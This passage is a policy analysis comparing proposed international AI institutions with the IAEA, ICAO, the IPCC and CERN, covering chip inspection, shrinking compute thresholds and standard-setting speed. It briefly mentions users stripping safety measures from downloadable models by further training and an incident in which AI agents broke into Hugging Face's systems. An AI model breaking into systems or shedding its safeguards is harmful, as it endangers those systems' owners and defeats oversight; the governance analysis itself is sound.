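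Horowitz and Kahn (2025) make this argument in economic terms in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. In their view, AI has no such input. They add that even one old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI's value rises gradually with performance. A line between having and not having the technology therefore makes sense for nuclear weapons but not for AI.

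Private ownership is the weakest of these objections, at least for inspection. The difference is real, and *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. But a comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all peaceful nuclear activity on a state's territory or under its jurisdiction, whoever carries it out. The government that signs must make sure its companies let inspectors in. An AI agreement could use the same method, although companies that can move their work abroad would be harder to hold to it.

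A more damaging difference, which Klyman and Piliero also raise, is that civil and military nuclear programmes are physically distinct. A power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel, so a country that does either attracts suspicion. AI has no such dividing line, because a system that helps chemists design drugs might also help someone make a nerve agent. Safeguards detect the diversion of material from peaceful use, so inspectors must be able to recognise peaceful use.

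These critics dispute which institution to copy, but they all still rely on precedents. Afina and Lewis recommend the US Food and Drug Administration, the IPCC and the International Telecommunication Union, while Horowitz and Kahn recommend standard-setters such as ICAO. Each of these alternatives needs the same scrutiny as the IAEA.

### Chips in place of uranium

The usual reply is that inspectors should look at the hardware. Hatz traces this reply to two works in particular. Baker (2023) studied the successes and failures of nuclear arms control. He concluded that verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors had already solved, provided governments focused on chips and prepared the methods and institutions in advance. Sastry and colleagues (2024) argued that chips are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain, which gives governments a degree of control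 over chips that they lack over data or algorithms.

Miles Brundage, a co-author of Ho's typology and the author of *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, thinks that the supply chain for computing is much easier to monitor than the nuclear one. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, whereas nine countries have nuclear weapons. Brundage imagines inspectors who know where the biggest data centres are, check that no chips have gone missing and audit the AI systems inside against safety standards.

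Horowitz and Kahn are more doubtful about the supply chain, citing reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips into China and expecting Chinese companies to catch up with the present manufacturers eventually. The smuggling shows that people have evaded controls, but it does not settle whether an inspectorate would be worthwhile, because people can smuggle small numbers of chips and still find it hard to assemble a very large cluster unnoticed. Their point about Chinese manufacturers is more serious, because if a second supply chain developed outside the agreement, inspectors would lose the complete register on which everything else depends.

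AI inspectors would also need to find out what chips were being used for, even if none were missing. Uranium has to leave its declared place or be processed further before it can go into a bomb, but a chip can train a forbidden model while it stays in its rack with its seal intact. The nearest nuclear equivalent is what the IAEA calls misuse, which includes secretly producing plutonium in a declared reactor. The IAEA looks for misuse by checking a plant's design and sampling its dust. An AI inspectorate would need some other way to check what the chips had been computing, which is harder than counting them.

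In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) distinguish two practices that AI writers tend to conflate. IAEA safeguards check what happens to civilian material inside a country. Arms control verification lets rival states check one another's compliance with negotiated limits, using methods that range from highly intrusive inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty to remote monitoring for nuclear tests. A rule that no company may train a model above a certain size looks more like the IAEA's work, while an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development looks more like arms control. Panda and McKeon add that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, though technology has limited it too, so better ways to monitor chips may not be enough.

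The two practices treat the great powers differently. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons, including the United States and China, accept IAEA safeguards only through voluntary offers. Each gives the agency a list of eligible civilian facilities, and the agency selects some to safeguard. Klyman and Piliero estimated in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for building AI models. An AI agency that copied the IAEA's arrangements would therefore exempt the two countries with most of this computing power from its strictest checks. OpenAI's proposal avoided this because it would have covered any project above a threshold, wherever it was.

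### A threshold that shrinks

An example shows why chips are an awkward substitute for plutonium. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 arithmetic operations, and that each chip sustains 4×10^14 operations per second. Each chip completes about 3.1×10^21 operations in ninety days (7,776,000 seconds), so finishing the training in that time takes roughly 32,000 chips. A cluster of that size is expensive and hard to hide.

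If researchers find more efficient methods that cut the computing power needed for the same ability tenfold in two years, the same model would then take about 3,200 chips for ninety days. After another two years at that pace, it would take 320. The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement, as the table shows.

| Fall in compute needed every two years | At the start | After two years | After four years |
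|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 32,000 chips | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| Fourfold | 32,000 chips | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Tenfold | 32,000 chips | 3,200 | 320 |

Faster chips would lower the numbers further, though inspectors could correct for this by measuring total computing power instead of counting chips. A patient developer could also use 16,000 chips for 180 days instead of 32,000 for 90. The IAEA faces a similar problem when a state removes material in small amounts over a long period, but the state must still accumulate the same total.

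The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not fallen in a comparable way, because a bomb-maker cannot download a better method that reduces it to 800 grams. The IAEA and the US Department of Energy disagree about how many kilograms to treat as significant, but this is because their assumptions differ, and the gap does not grow every year.

A regulator could respond by regularly lowering the threshold, which would keep the rule meaningful but bring in many more sites. Brundage expects it to be quite feasible to track the ten largest data centres, much harder to track the top hundred, and harder again to track the top thousand. As the requirement for a given dangerous ability falls, data centres further down that ranking can meet it. Moore's arithmetic for plutonium suggests how much work lower thresholds could add, since halving one threshold would roughly double the inspections.

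How much this matters depends on the purpose of the inspections. If governments mainly want to watch the most advanced projects, whose abilities nobody has seen before, they can follow the largest clusters even as chip requirements fall, because frontier developers will probably keep using as many chips as they can get. If governments want to stop a known ability from spreading, chip counts will help only for a few years. The nuclear comparison is therefore least reliable for this second purpose, even though it is the one closest to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's aim of stopping the spread of the bomb.

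Ho and colleagues' typology runs into this problem because it reserves input control mainly for after costs have fallen. If costs fall because training needs less computing power, each project will then need fewer chips, and inspectors will be less likely to notice it.

Brundage compares AI with the Iran negotiations, in which diplomats tried to keep Iran about a year away from being able to build a weapon so that others would have time to react. He thinks the equivalent interval for AI could be months but might conceivably be hours or even seconds, for example if a company switched off an important safety feature. An inspection schedule based on conversion times would be useless if the interval were hours or seconds. He suggests AI auditors might eventually help, though he says nobody knows how well they would work.

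### Bias or a sensible search

The choice of chips as the thing to inspect is weak evidence of precedent bias. Someone looking for AI's equivalent of uranium would choose chips, but so would someone who had never thought about the IAEA and asked only which ingredients of AI an outsider could inspect. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and skilled people can change employers, while advanced chips are expensive physical objects from a handful of suppliers.

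Two further facts suggest that the choice was sound. Governments already restricted semiconductor exports when Ho and colleagues drew up their functions in 2023, so the idea of controlling chips did not depend on plans for an inspectorate. Some critics of the nuclear comparison also accept the choice. Klyman and Piliero reject copying "from the nuclear playbook", but they single out computing power as the part of AI that governments can control.

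According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues, who developed the chip comparison, acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. They also acknowledge that releasing a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, creates a risk with no direct nuclear parallel. They say they are borrowing only the logic of controlling an input. Released models are therefore a known difficulty, but still a large one. Klyman and Piliero note that developers offer many models just one generation behind the leading ones as free downloads, and that users can cheaply remove the safety measures with some further training. A register of large clusters would not detect this.

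Precedent bias is more plausible in what designers do after they have chosen to count chips. A fixed limit on training operations, with no procedure for revising it, would wrongly assume that a threshold for AI can be as stable as the 8 kg figure. An inspectorate that mainly looked for missing chips would treat diversion as the main risk, although the likelier offence is forbidden work on chips that are where they should be. Both mistakes would come from copying the accounting system along with the principle behind it. Brundage's version avoids the second mistake because his inspectors would audit AI systems as well as hardware.

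The claim about countable materials is therefore only partly right. Safeguards began with counting nuclear material, and much of the work is still done that way. But writers on the IAEA model often discuss the difference between uranium and software, and they propose chips as the thing to count, so the claim does not show that the typologies overlooked this difference. Whether counting chips would be good enough depends mostly on how fast the computing power needed for training falls and on whether anyone can verify what a chip has been used for.

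### What else writers do with the nuclear comparison

An argument about whether to copy the IAEA covers only a small part of what scholars have taken from nuclear history. Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language works that link AI with nuclear terms such as "arms control" and "Atoms for Peace", and then followed up their references. A work qualified if it was mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or wanted to extend existing law to AI weapons. The remaining 43 fall into four groups:

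- Studies of the early nuclear years ask how scientists and governments reacted to a dangerous new technology. Ord, for example, found that Soviet spies penetrated the American bomb project, and concluded that AI developers cannot count on secrecy to give them time for safety work at the last minute.
- Studies of security and strategy borrow ideas about rivalry. Stafford and colleagues combined a model of arms races with a model of patent races, and found that spending on safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.
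- Studies of international institutions and agreements include the proposals for an IAEA for AI, along with work on arms control treaties.
- Studies of domestic regulation look at nuclear safety agencies, accident reporting and liability. One recommendation is that developers should have to show in advance that certain risks fall below a set level.

Precedent bias in the design of international bodies is mainly a danger for the third group and for strategy studies that propose controls on chips. Ord's work gives a warning but proposes no institution that could inherit features from a precedent. Hatz found that the analogy supplies concepts and warnings and also makes bold proposals respectable, and this last use carries some risk of bias. Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. This widens the range of options, but only toward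 one kind, a monopoly over physical inputs.

Hatz's method also favours the analogy somewhat. Scholars who think nuclear history has little to teach about AI are unlikely to study it in detail, and Hatz excluded general discussions that did not engage with a nuclear case. The review shows convincingly that the comparison can be useful in several ways, but it cannot show how often the comparison misleads people who use it more casually, as most politicians and executives do.

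That casual use has become the main subject of dispute. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) writes that the nuclear analogy seems to have prevailed over dozens of others and is misdirecting AI policy. Her examples come from the race to build the bomb more than from the effort to control it. A commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and the American energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The precedent in both cases is the Manhattan Project, not the IAEA, and it supports speed and national advantage instead of inspection.

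Gibbons does find the comparison helpful in one respect. She argues that in both fields too much depends on one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can make a decision that eventually harms millions of people. The harm from AI would come later and less directly, when people misused a model the company had released. She quotes an essay by Christopher David LaRoche and Panda, who see nothing in the nuclear world comparable to the public release of a powerful and improvable technology.

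In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. Panda and McKeon nevertheless think verification is one of the areas where the nuclear analogy, despite its problems, gives useful guidance. They want nuclear and AI specialists to work on verification together now, while the politics are still unpromising, so that the methods exist if governments ever decide to use them.

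## ICAO: standards for a technology that changes slowly

Horowitz and Kahn reject the IAEA as a model for AI and recommend standard-setters such as ICAO instead. An ICAO for AI would write common safety rules and check whether governments applied them, without counting chips. The claim about countable materials is therefore a weak objection to the rules themselves. The claim about slow technology is a stronger one, because a rule that takes years to adopt is useful only if it still fits the technology by then.

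### How ICAO makes a standard

ICAO works under the Chicago Convention, a treaty that 52 countries met to negotiate in 1944, and it now has 193 member states. In principle they must follow its standards, while its recommended practices are only advice. ICAO manages more than 12,000 of these rules, on subjects from pilot licences to the transport of lithium batteries. David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz describe most of the procedure in a chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024):

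1. A proposal reaches the Council, ICAO's governing body of 36 states. According to Poland's Civil Aviation Authority, it can also start in a committee or panel.
2. The Council refers it to the Air Navigation Commission, whose 19 members the Council appoints from states' nominees. One of the Commission's 17 technical panels studies the problem and may draft a standard. The panels' experts give technical advice and do not represent a country.
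3. The Commission reviews the draft and sends it to states and industry for comment. As Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard* explains, the Commission then revises its recommendation and adds an impact assessment and a plan for implementation.
4. The Council adopts the standard if two-thirds of its members approve.
5. Member states have three months to object. Unless a majority of them do, the standard takes effect four months after the Council's vote.
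6. Each state writes the standard into its own law. A state that intends to deviate from it notifies ICAO of a "difference".

ICAO says a standard usually takes about two years from first proposal to adoption, though this varies with the subject and its priority. That figure covers only the first four steps. National law-making takes additional time, and in the United States the requirement to publish a draft rule and invite comments can prolong it further.

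Each rule change takes two years, but ICAO can revise many rules in that time because it handles many proposals at once. A slow procedure can keep thousands of rules reasonably up to date if each changes only occasionally, but it works poorly for a rule that needs changing every few months.

### Audits of governments

ICAO also audits how its members regulate aviation. Its auditors compare a country's laws and regulations with the international standards and publish reports that identify any significant safety concerns. They do not audit airlines or airports, which are the responsibility of each country's own aviation authority.

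ICAO cannot punish a country that fails to meet its standards, but other countries can. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does its own assessments against those standards and rates each country Category 1 (compliant) or Category 2 (non-compliant). After the FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, and US airlines could not sell seats on Mexican airlines' flights under their own codes. The FAA gave Mexico's regulator technical help and restored Mexico's Category 1 rating in September 2023.

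The penalty was moderate, since it stopped Mexican airlines from expanding in the world's largest air service market but did not shut them out. It also followed an American audit, and the United States used access to its market to enforce ICAO's standard. Other large markets have similar restrictions. The European Union bans individual airlines with serious safety deficiencies, and China recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards.

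### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) is the AI proposal closest to this arrangement. It describes how a standard-setting body might work in much more detail than either typology. Trager, Lewis Ho and Allison Carnegie also worked on the four-model typology, and Villalobos also worked on the seven-model review.

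An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify jurisdictions (countries or other territories with their own regulators) that had adopted the standards in law and could enforce them. Each jurisdiction's own regulator would deal with the companies. Certified jurisdictions would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and might also refuse to sell advanced chips to those jurisdictions.

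One possible standard would require each country to license models trained with more than a set number of operations (such as 10^24), the companies that train them, and large data centres (such as those with more than 1,000 specialised chips). The standard would also bar data centres from renting computing power to unlicensed companies.

The scheme gives countries several reasons to join and to comply:

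- A country outside it would lose access to members' markets, and perhaps to their chips.
- A country with leading AI companies could inspect them itself, so it would have less reason to fear that foreign inspectors would carry off trade secrets.
- A small country could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, which would be cheaper than building a technical agency.
- A country might have to enforce the trade restrictions to keep its own certificate.

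The last of these addresses a common weakness of international agreements. Punishing a violator is a burden, so each government would rather leave it to others. If every member's domestic law already contains the restrictions, punishment happens by default, and governments have to coordinate to prevent it. Trager and colleagues say that a similar requirement has worked well in parts of shipping regulation. They also concede that such an agreement would take more political will to launch, and that if one important market left, a series of others could follow.

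That danger is greater for AI than for aviation. Trager and colleagues observe that the most powerful states have compatible interests in aviation but somewhat divergent ones in AI. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China, so either could leave and still have a large market of its own.

The import rule also relies on officials being able to identify what it covers, which is much easier for aircraft than for AI. When an airliner arrives at an airport, officials can see which country registered it and can turn it away. Nobody can tell by looking at a car or a spreadsheet program which AI model helped to design it. As more companies use AI for ordinary work, the rule would apply to a growing share of all trade, and customs officers would have to trust the exporters' paperwork. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical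 products and expect that export-control methods would have to evolve. They mention techniques for marking digital files, but a mark on a file does not show which model helped to design a car. The claim about countable materials therefore becomes relevant again when the rule has to be enforced.

### Whether certification would be quick

Trager and colleagues write that their model "enables agile standard setting, monitoring, and enforcement". They attribute this to a division of labour in which the international body agrees only minimum standards and checks governments, while governments deal with companies. A domestic regulator could indeed act on a violation faster than an international agency that had to refer the matter to the UN Security Council. A short list of minimum standards should also be easier to negotiate than a long one.

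Neither point shows that the organisation could change an existing standard quickly. Trager and colleagues want governments to agree on the structure of the regime within six months of a summit, but they explicitly treat the standards as a separate task that depends on international consensus. They note that the limit on training operations would need adjusting as methods improve, but their section on the organisation's standards does not say who would adjust it or how often. The claim of agility is therefore convincing for enforcement but not for standard-setting.

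### What happens to AI in two years

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The tasks are mostly in software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double about 6.7 times in two years (24 ÷ 3.6), growing about 100-fold. If an ICAO-style panel took up a proposal when the best models could do one-hour tasks, the Council would vote on it two years later, when they could do hundred-hour tasks.

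METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a longer doubling time of around seven months for the earlier period, 2019 to 2025. The table shows how much the horizon would grow at each rate while a standard was being prepared.

| Doubling time | Six-month procedure | One-year procedure | Two-year procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |

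Small errors in the doubling time greatly change the estimate of growth over two years. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and found that this changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. A 10 per cent error in the 3.6-month doubling time would still put two-year growth anywhere between about 67-fold and 170-fold.

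It is also unclear how much progress a hundredfold increase represents. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mostly affects comparisons with older models, because the best public models can now do tasks of up to 27 hours, and above 30 minutes difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length.

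*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a broader objection, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI to argue that models can handle only much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the task lengths estimated from the chart were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart would predict. The hundredfold figure thus measures progress on test tasks, and progress in ordinary work may be considerably slower.

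Even elevenfold growth is a lot for one round of rule-making. But the time horizon measures how fast AI changes, not how fast rules go out of date. A duty to report serious accidents would make as much sense for a model that can work for a hundred hours as for a model that can work for one hour.

Like a chip threshold, a limit on training operations ages much faster because training methods improve. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so by the time a new limit takes effect, it could already miss models as capable as those that prompted it. Standards that name particular tests or safety techniques could age just as badly, because developers may find new techniques and the tests may become inadequate for newer models.

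### Faster experts and smaller groups

Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem and discuss it first among the challenges for an Advanced AI Governance Organization. They write that international standard-setting tends to be slow while frontier AI is moving quickly and unpredictably, and that frontier models from a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. They suggest that the organisation may need to work with faster expert bodies and use expedited procedures. Smaller groups of states, either those with leading AI industries or like-minded ones with relevant expertise, might address urgent risks at first.

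These suggestions do not yet amount to a design, and ICAO already has a version of each. Its technical panels are expert bodies, its 36-member Council votes on behalf of 193 member states, and it can speed up high-priority proposals. Even so, a standard typically takes two years.

Experts would save much time only if they could decide something without waiting for governments. A design would have to specify which questions they could settle, how long their decisions would last and how governments could overrule them. For example, governments might agree by treaty that developers must test any model above a certain limit, and let a technical board reset the limit every six months. The new limit would apply at once unless a majority of governments objected. ICAO already treats silence as consent in the three months after a Council vote, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a faster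 route for some changes. Regular resets would address the problem of speed, at least for that one limit, although AI might still advance threefold on METR's measure between revisions.

Smaller groups would help only if their members agreed. The states with the most advanced AI include the United States and China, so a group of frontier states would be small but divided. A group of like-minded states would probably decide faster, but it would leave out one of those two countries. Ho and colleagues add that such groups may find it harder to enlist other countries later.

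Speed is therefore a known difficulty in both the four-model typology and the seven-model review for the Institute for Law & AI, where Maas and Villalobos ask what rules should govern updating an institution's mandate as AI develops, and leave the question to future research. The problem of speed is weak evidence of precedent bias. ICAO is slow largely because many governments have to consent, and a treaty body with no precedent would face the same delay. Trager and colleagues also discuss private organisations such as ICANN, which can act faster than treaty bodies but which many governments regard as lacking legitimate oversight. They seem to have known about the faster alternatives and to have hesitated because of concerns about oversight.

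### Rules that last longer

A standard-setter could also write rules that need changing less often by setting a required result and letting companies choose the method. ICAO has some of these performance-based rules as well as prescriptive ones, which specify the method. Its noise standards set a maximum level for aircraft, so a manufacturer can introduce a quieter engine design without waiting for a new rule. ICAO's safety management framework is flexible in another way, because it requires clear responsibilities, policies and procedures rather than particular equipment.

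*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) similarly recommends that certificates emphasise criteria of lasting value, such as ethics training for developers, and that certifiers adjust the technical criteria as AI changes. Trager and colleagues would let each country choose its own regulatory methods, and would probably judge the country partly by whether its system achieved a defined set of outcomes, as FATF does in its reviews. To that extent their design adapts to fast-changing technology, even without a timetable for revising standards.

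Performance-based rules require a measurable result. An inspector can measure an aircraft's noise with a microphone, and the measurements are comparable from year to year. No such instrument exists for the safety of an AI model. Trager and colleagues describe testing models for dangerous abilities as an emerging field and warn that new models' abilities may be unpredictable. Kinniment and colleagues say in the full title of their report that the capabilities they study "are getting harder to measure".

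A rule such as "no model may give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon" could stay in force for decades, but the tests used to apply it might need replacing every few months. Such a rule is still an improvement, because governments would have to agree only once on the result they wanted, and technical staff could revise the tests. Those staff would also have considerable power, since they could weaken the rule by making the tests easier, without any government voting for it. Lasting criteria such as ethics training avoid the measurement problem, but meeting them is little indication of whether a particular model is dangerous.

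### How slowly ICAO moves in practice

ICAO can take much longer than two years, as it has with aircraft emissions. Commercial aircraft produce about 2.5 per cent of the world's carbon emissions, and the European Union grew so impatient with ICAO's progress that it created a trading scheme that would also cover foreign airlines. ICAO's compromise was a global scheme called CORSIA, in which participation is voluntary until it becomes mandatory in 2027. China was publicly denouncing the plan by September 2019, and both China and Russia have refused to commit to the voluntary phase.

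The dispute behind this delay of more than seven years is largely about who should bear the cost, and has little to do with the pace of technology. China and Russia object that the targets and deadlines would unfairly penalise developing countries. The usual two years may therefore be a reasonable guide only for rules that most governments want, such as standards for collision-warning equipment. A rule that held back some countries' AI industries more than others' would be more like the emissions scheme.

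In an emergency, aviation can respond much faster, because national authorities do not have to wait for ICAO. When an airliner crashed in the Sinai desert in 2015 shortly after leaving Sharm el-Sheikh, Britain stopped all flights to and from that airport. National authorities also grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. In such cases ICAO may investigate and recommend improvements, but it does not order flights to stop.

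Trager and colleagues keep this arrangement by leaving action against a company to domestic regulators. It would work reasonably well for a model that a company runs on its own servers, because a regulator could order the company to switch it off. But a company that has released a model for download cannot withdraw the copies other people hold.

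## The IPCC and CERN: settled science and open research

The IPCC assesses other people's published research, and CERN does research of its own. Unlike the IAEA and ICAO, neither sets requirements for governments or checks whether they are met, so neither has to count materials or write rules that might go out of date. People who want a scientific panel or a shared laboratory for AI may still borrow assumptions from the IPCC and CERN, mainly about how settled the science is and who can see the evidence.

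### How the IPCC works

The IPCC's members are governments, but scientists write its reports. A report goes through four main stages:

1. Governments agree on an outline and nominate experts, and a bureau of elected scientists chooses the authors.
2. The authors assess published research. They do no new research for the report.
3. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second.
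4. Government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors present.

Ho and colleagues note that any change to the summary must be consistent with the underlying scientific report. Delegates can soften or delete a sentence but cannot add a claim that the report does not support.

Ho and colleagues cite an IPCC assessment by 234 scientists from 66 states, who drew on 14,000 papers. Those figures cover only the 2021 volume on physical science, one of three main volumes in the IPCC's sixth assessment. A full assessment cycle usually takes five to seven years, but the sixth ran from 2015 to 2023. If a panel had begun a five-to-seven-year cycle when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, it would finish between late 2027 and late 2029.

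This procedure suits climate science for three reasons. Researchers had published on the subject for decades, so the IPCC had a large literature to assess. Most of the measurements come from public weather services, research institutes and satellites, so other scientists can check them. The climate also changes slowly enough that a finding from the first year of a cycle is nearly always still true in the last.

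### Two objections to an IPCC for AI

In their review for the Institute for Law & AI, Maas and Villalobos report two objections, each denying that AI meets one of these conditions. Roberts argues that AI governance is too immature for an IPCC, because governments and scientists carried out joint climate assessments for almost two decades before founding the IPCC itself. He adds that experts agree much less about some AI risks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that researchers who study digital technologies often cannot get the data, whereas climate researchers have plenty of data and understand the mechanisms well.

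Ho and colleagues partly share Roberts's concern. They point to the relative lack of research on the risks of advanced AI and suggest that their proposed Commission on Frontier AI could encourage more by holding conferences and publishing research agendas. They also warn that if governments nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, political interests could influence the Commission, because AI has no robust scientific discipline like climate science to act as a buffer. They conclude that a Commission with broad political representation might fail to build a consensus, and that less formal panels with less political authority might suit the pace of AI better.

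Neither objection shows that those who proposed these panels copied the IPCC's timetable. Kemp and others, who supported the French and Canadian plan of 2018, suggested a full assessment every three years and quick assessments of special issues in between. Some proponents cite the IPCC more for its reputation than for its procedure. Bremmer and Suleyman, for example, cite it as a model for a scientifically and geopolitically independent body, although governments approve its summaries.

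### The UN's scientific panel

Governments have since created a panel that can be compared with the precedent. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The panel's task is to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, outside the military domain. It must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and may add thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary.

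Governments had less control over the choice of experts than they have at the IPCC. The UN held an open call, in which it considered governments' nominees, and the secretary-general chose 40 of more than 2,600 candidates, the Inquirer reported. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington.

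By late 2026 the Panel had published two documents. The first was a preliminary report, released on 1 July, almost four months after the Panel's first meeting; the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. The preliminary report describes an intensive process of more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in person, and its benchmark data ran to the spring of 2026, only a few months before its release (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The second document, published on 21 September, was a brief about an incident that had ended in July, in which AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For comparison, the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming took almost three years from the governments' request to publication.

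The Panel's future is less secure than the IPCC's. The General Assembly will review the Panel in the session that begins in September 2027 and may then decide whether to continue it. António Guterres, who supported the Panel, is stepping down as secretary-general. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists building on the preliminary report among his successor's main tasks.

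### The International AI Safety Report

The second new assessment began outside the UN. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned a series of reports on the capabilities and emerging risks of general-purpose AI and how to make it safe. The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026, about a year after the first. Shorter updates are published between editions. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to an advisory panel. The contributors include people from universities and from organisations such as Demos, a British think tank, and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems.

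The table compares the two with the IPCC.

| Feature | IPCC | UN Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate change, its effects and possible responses | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI |
| Choice of experts | Governments nominate them and a scientific bureau selects authors | The secretary-general recommends 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them | Experts write under a chair, and governments nominate an advisory panel |
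| Material | Published research | Existing research | Existing research |
| Final say over the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The Panel's members | The experts |
| Interval between full reports | Usually five to seven years | One year | About one year |
| Shorter publications | Special reports | Thematic briefs | Updates between editions |

Both bodies kept the IPCC's basic task of assessing existing research, and both gave governments a part in choosing people. They dropped line-by-line approval and shortened the cycle to about a year. Even a year is long for AI, because the time horizon METR measures would grow about tenfold in that time at its latest rate. But a panel that can publish a brief within two months of an incident does not depend on its annual report alone.

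Both designs are therefore built for speed, which counts against precedent bias. So does the Panel's treatment of disagreement. Its mandate is to record where scientists disagree as well as where they agree, and its members broadly support the preliminary report without each endorsing every point. That partly answers Roberts, because an assessment can be useful to governments before the science has settled, though it cannot have the same authority as an assessment of settled science. On the most serious question, whether people might lose control of AI with catastrophic results, the Panel could only report that experts disagree and that no reliable estimate of the likelihood exists.

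Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, co-authored Ho and colleagues' paper, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. The paper treats the IPCC's line-by-line approval as an option for a Commission whose main concern is legitimacy, so at least some of the people involved knew about the procedure and were willing to do without it.

### What governments lost with line-by-line approval

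A government that has approved a text line by line finds it awkward to reject it later. That argument does not apply to the UN Panel's findings, which are not subject to UN review or approval, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

The UN General Assembly adopted the Panel's terms of reference without a vote in August 2025. When it appointed the members six months later, the United States objected that the selection was not transparent and said it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Two Americans sit on the Panel, but they do not represent their government, which can ignore the Panel's reports without contradicting anything it has signed.

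On the other hand, an American delegation with a veto over each line could have delayed or weakened the summary. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by the former UN negotiator Tony Oweke, describes a fragile balance between governments' need for assessments that take account of politics and scientists' need for freedom from political influence. Institutions that lose this balance also lose their authority. The IPCC accepts delay in return for governments' commitment. The UN Panel has made the opposite choice, and it is too new to know whether governments will act on reports they did not approve.

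### How CERN works

CERN's member states fund it roughly in proportion to their national income. Together they have built machines that no European country would have built alone, such as the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring that collides protons. CERN's founding convention rules out work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available.

CERN's members lose little when rival countries read their research, because a discovery about the Higgs boson gives nobody a weapon or a product to sell. Some of CERN's inventions do have commercial value, and Ho and colleagues take its handling of these as a model for their AI Safety Project. The project would publish its safety findings for everyone to use, while member states would jointly own its other inventions or license them cheaply.

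### What a "CERN for AI" keeps

Ho and colleagues' Safety Project keeps CERN's scale and its shared equipment. Its international standing could also attract researchers who might not otherwise work on AI safety. But the design differs from CERN in several respects:

- Experts from companies and civil society would take part. Ho and colleagues expect AI companies to help launch the Project alongside governments such as those of Britain and the United States.
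- The Project might restrict its membership at first and broaden it later.
- It would limit what each researcher could see, control how researchers used the models and review work internally. The aim is to stop anyone copying a model or learning how to build one, while still letting other scientists scrutinise the results.
- It would get its models through agreements with the companies that develop them.

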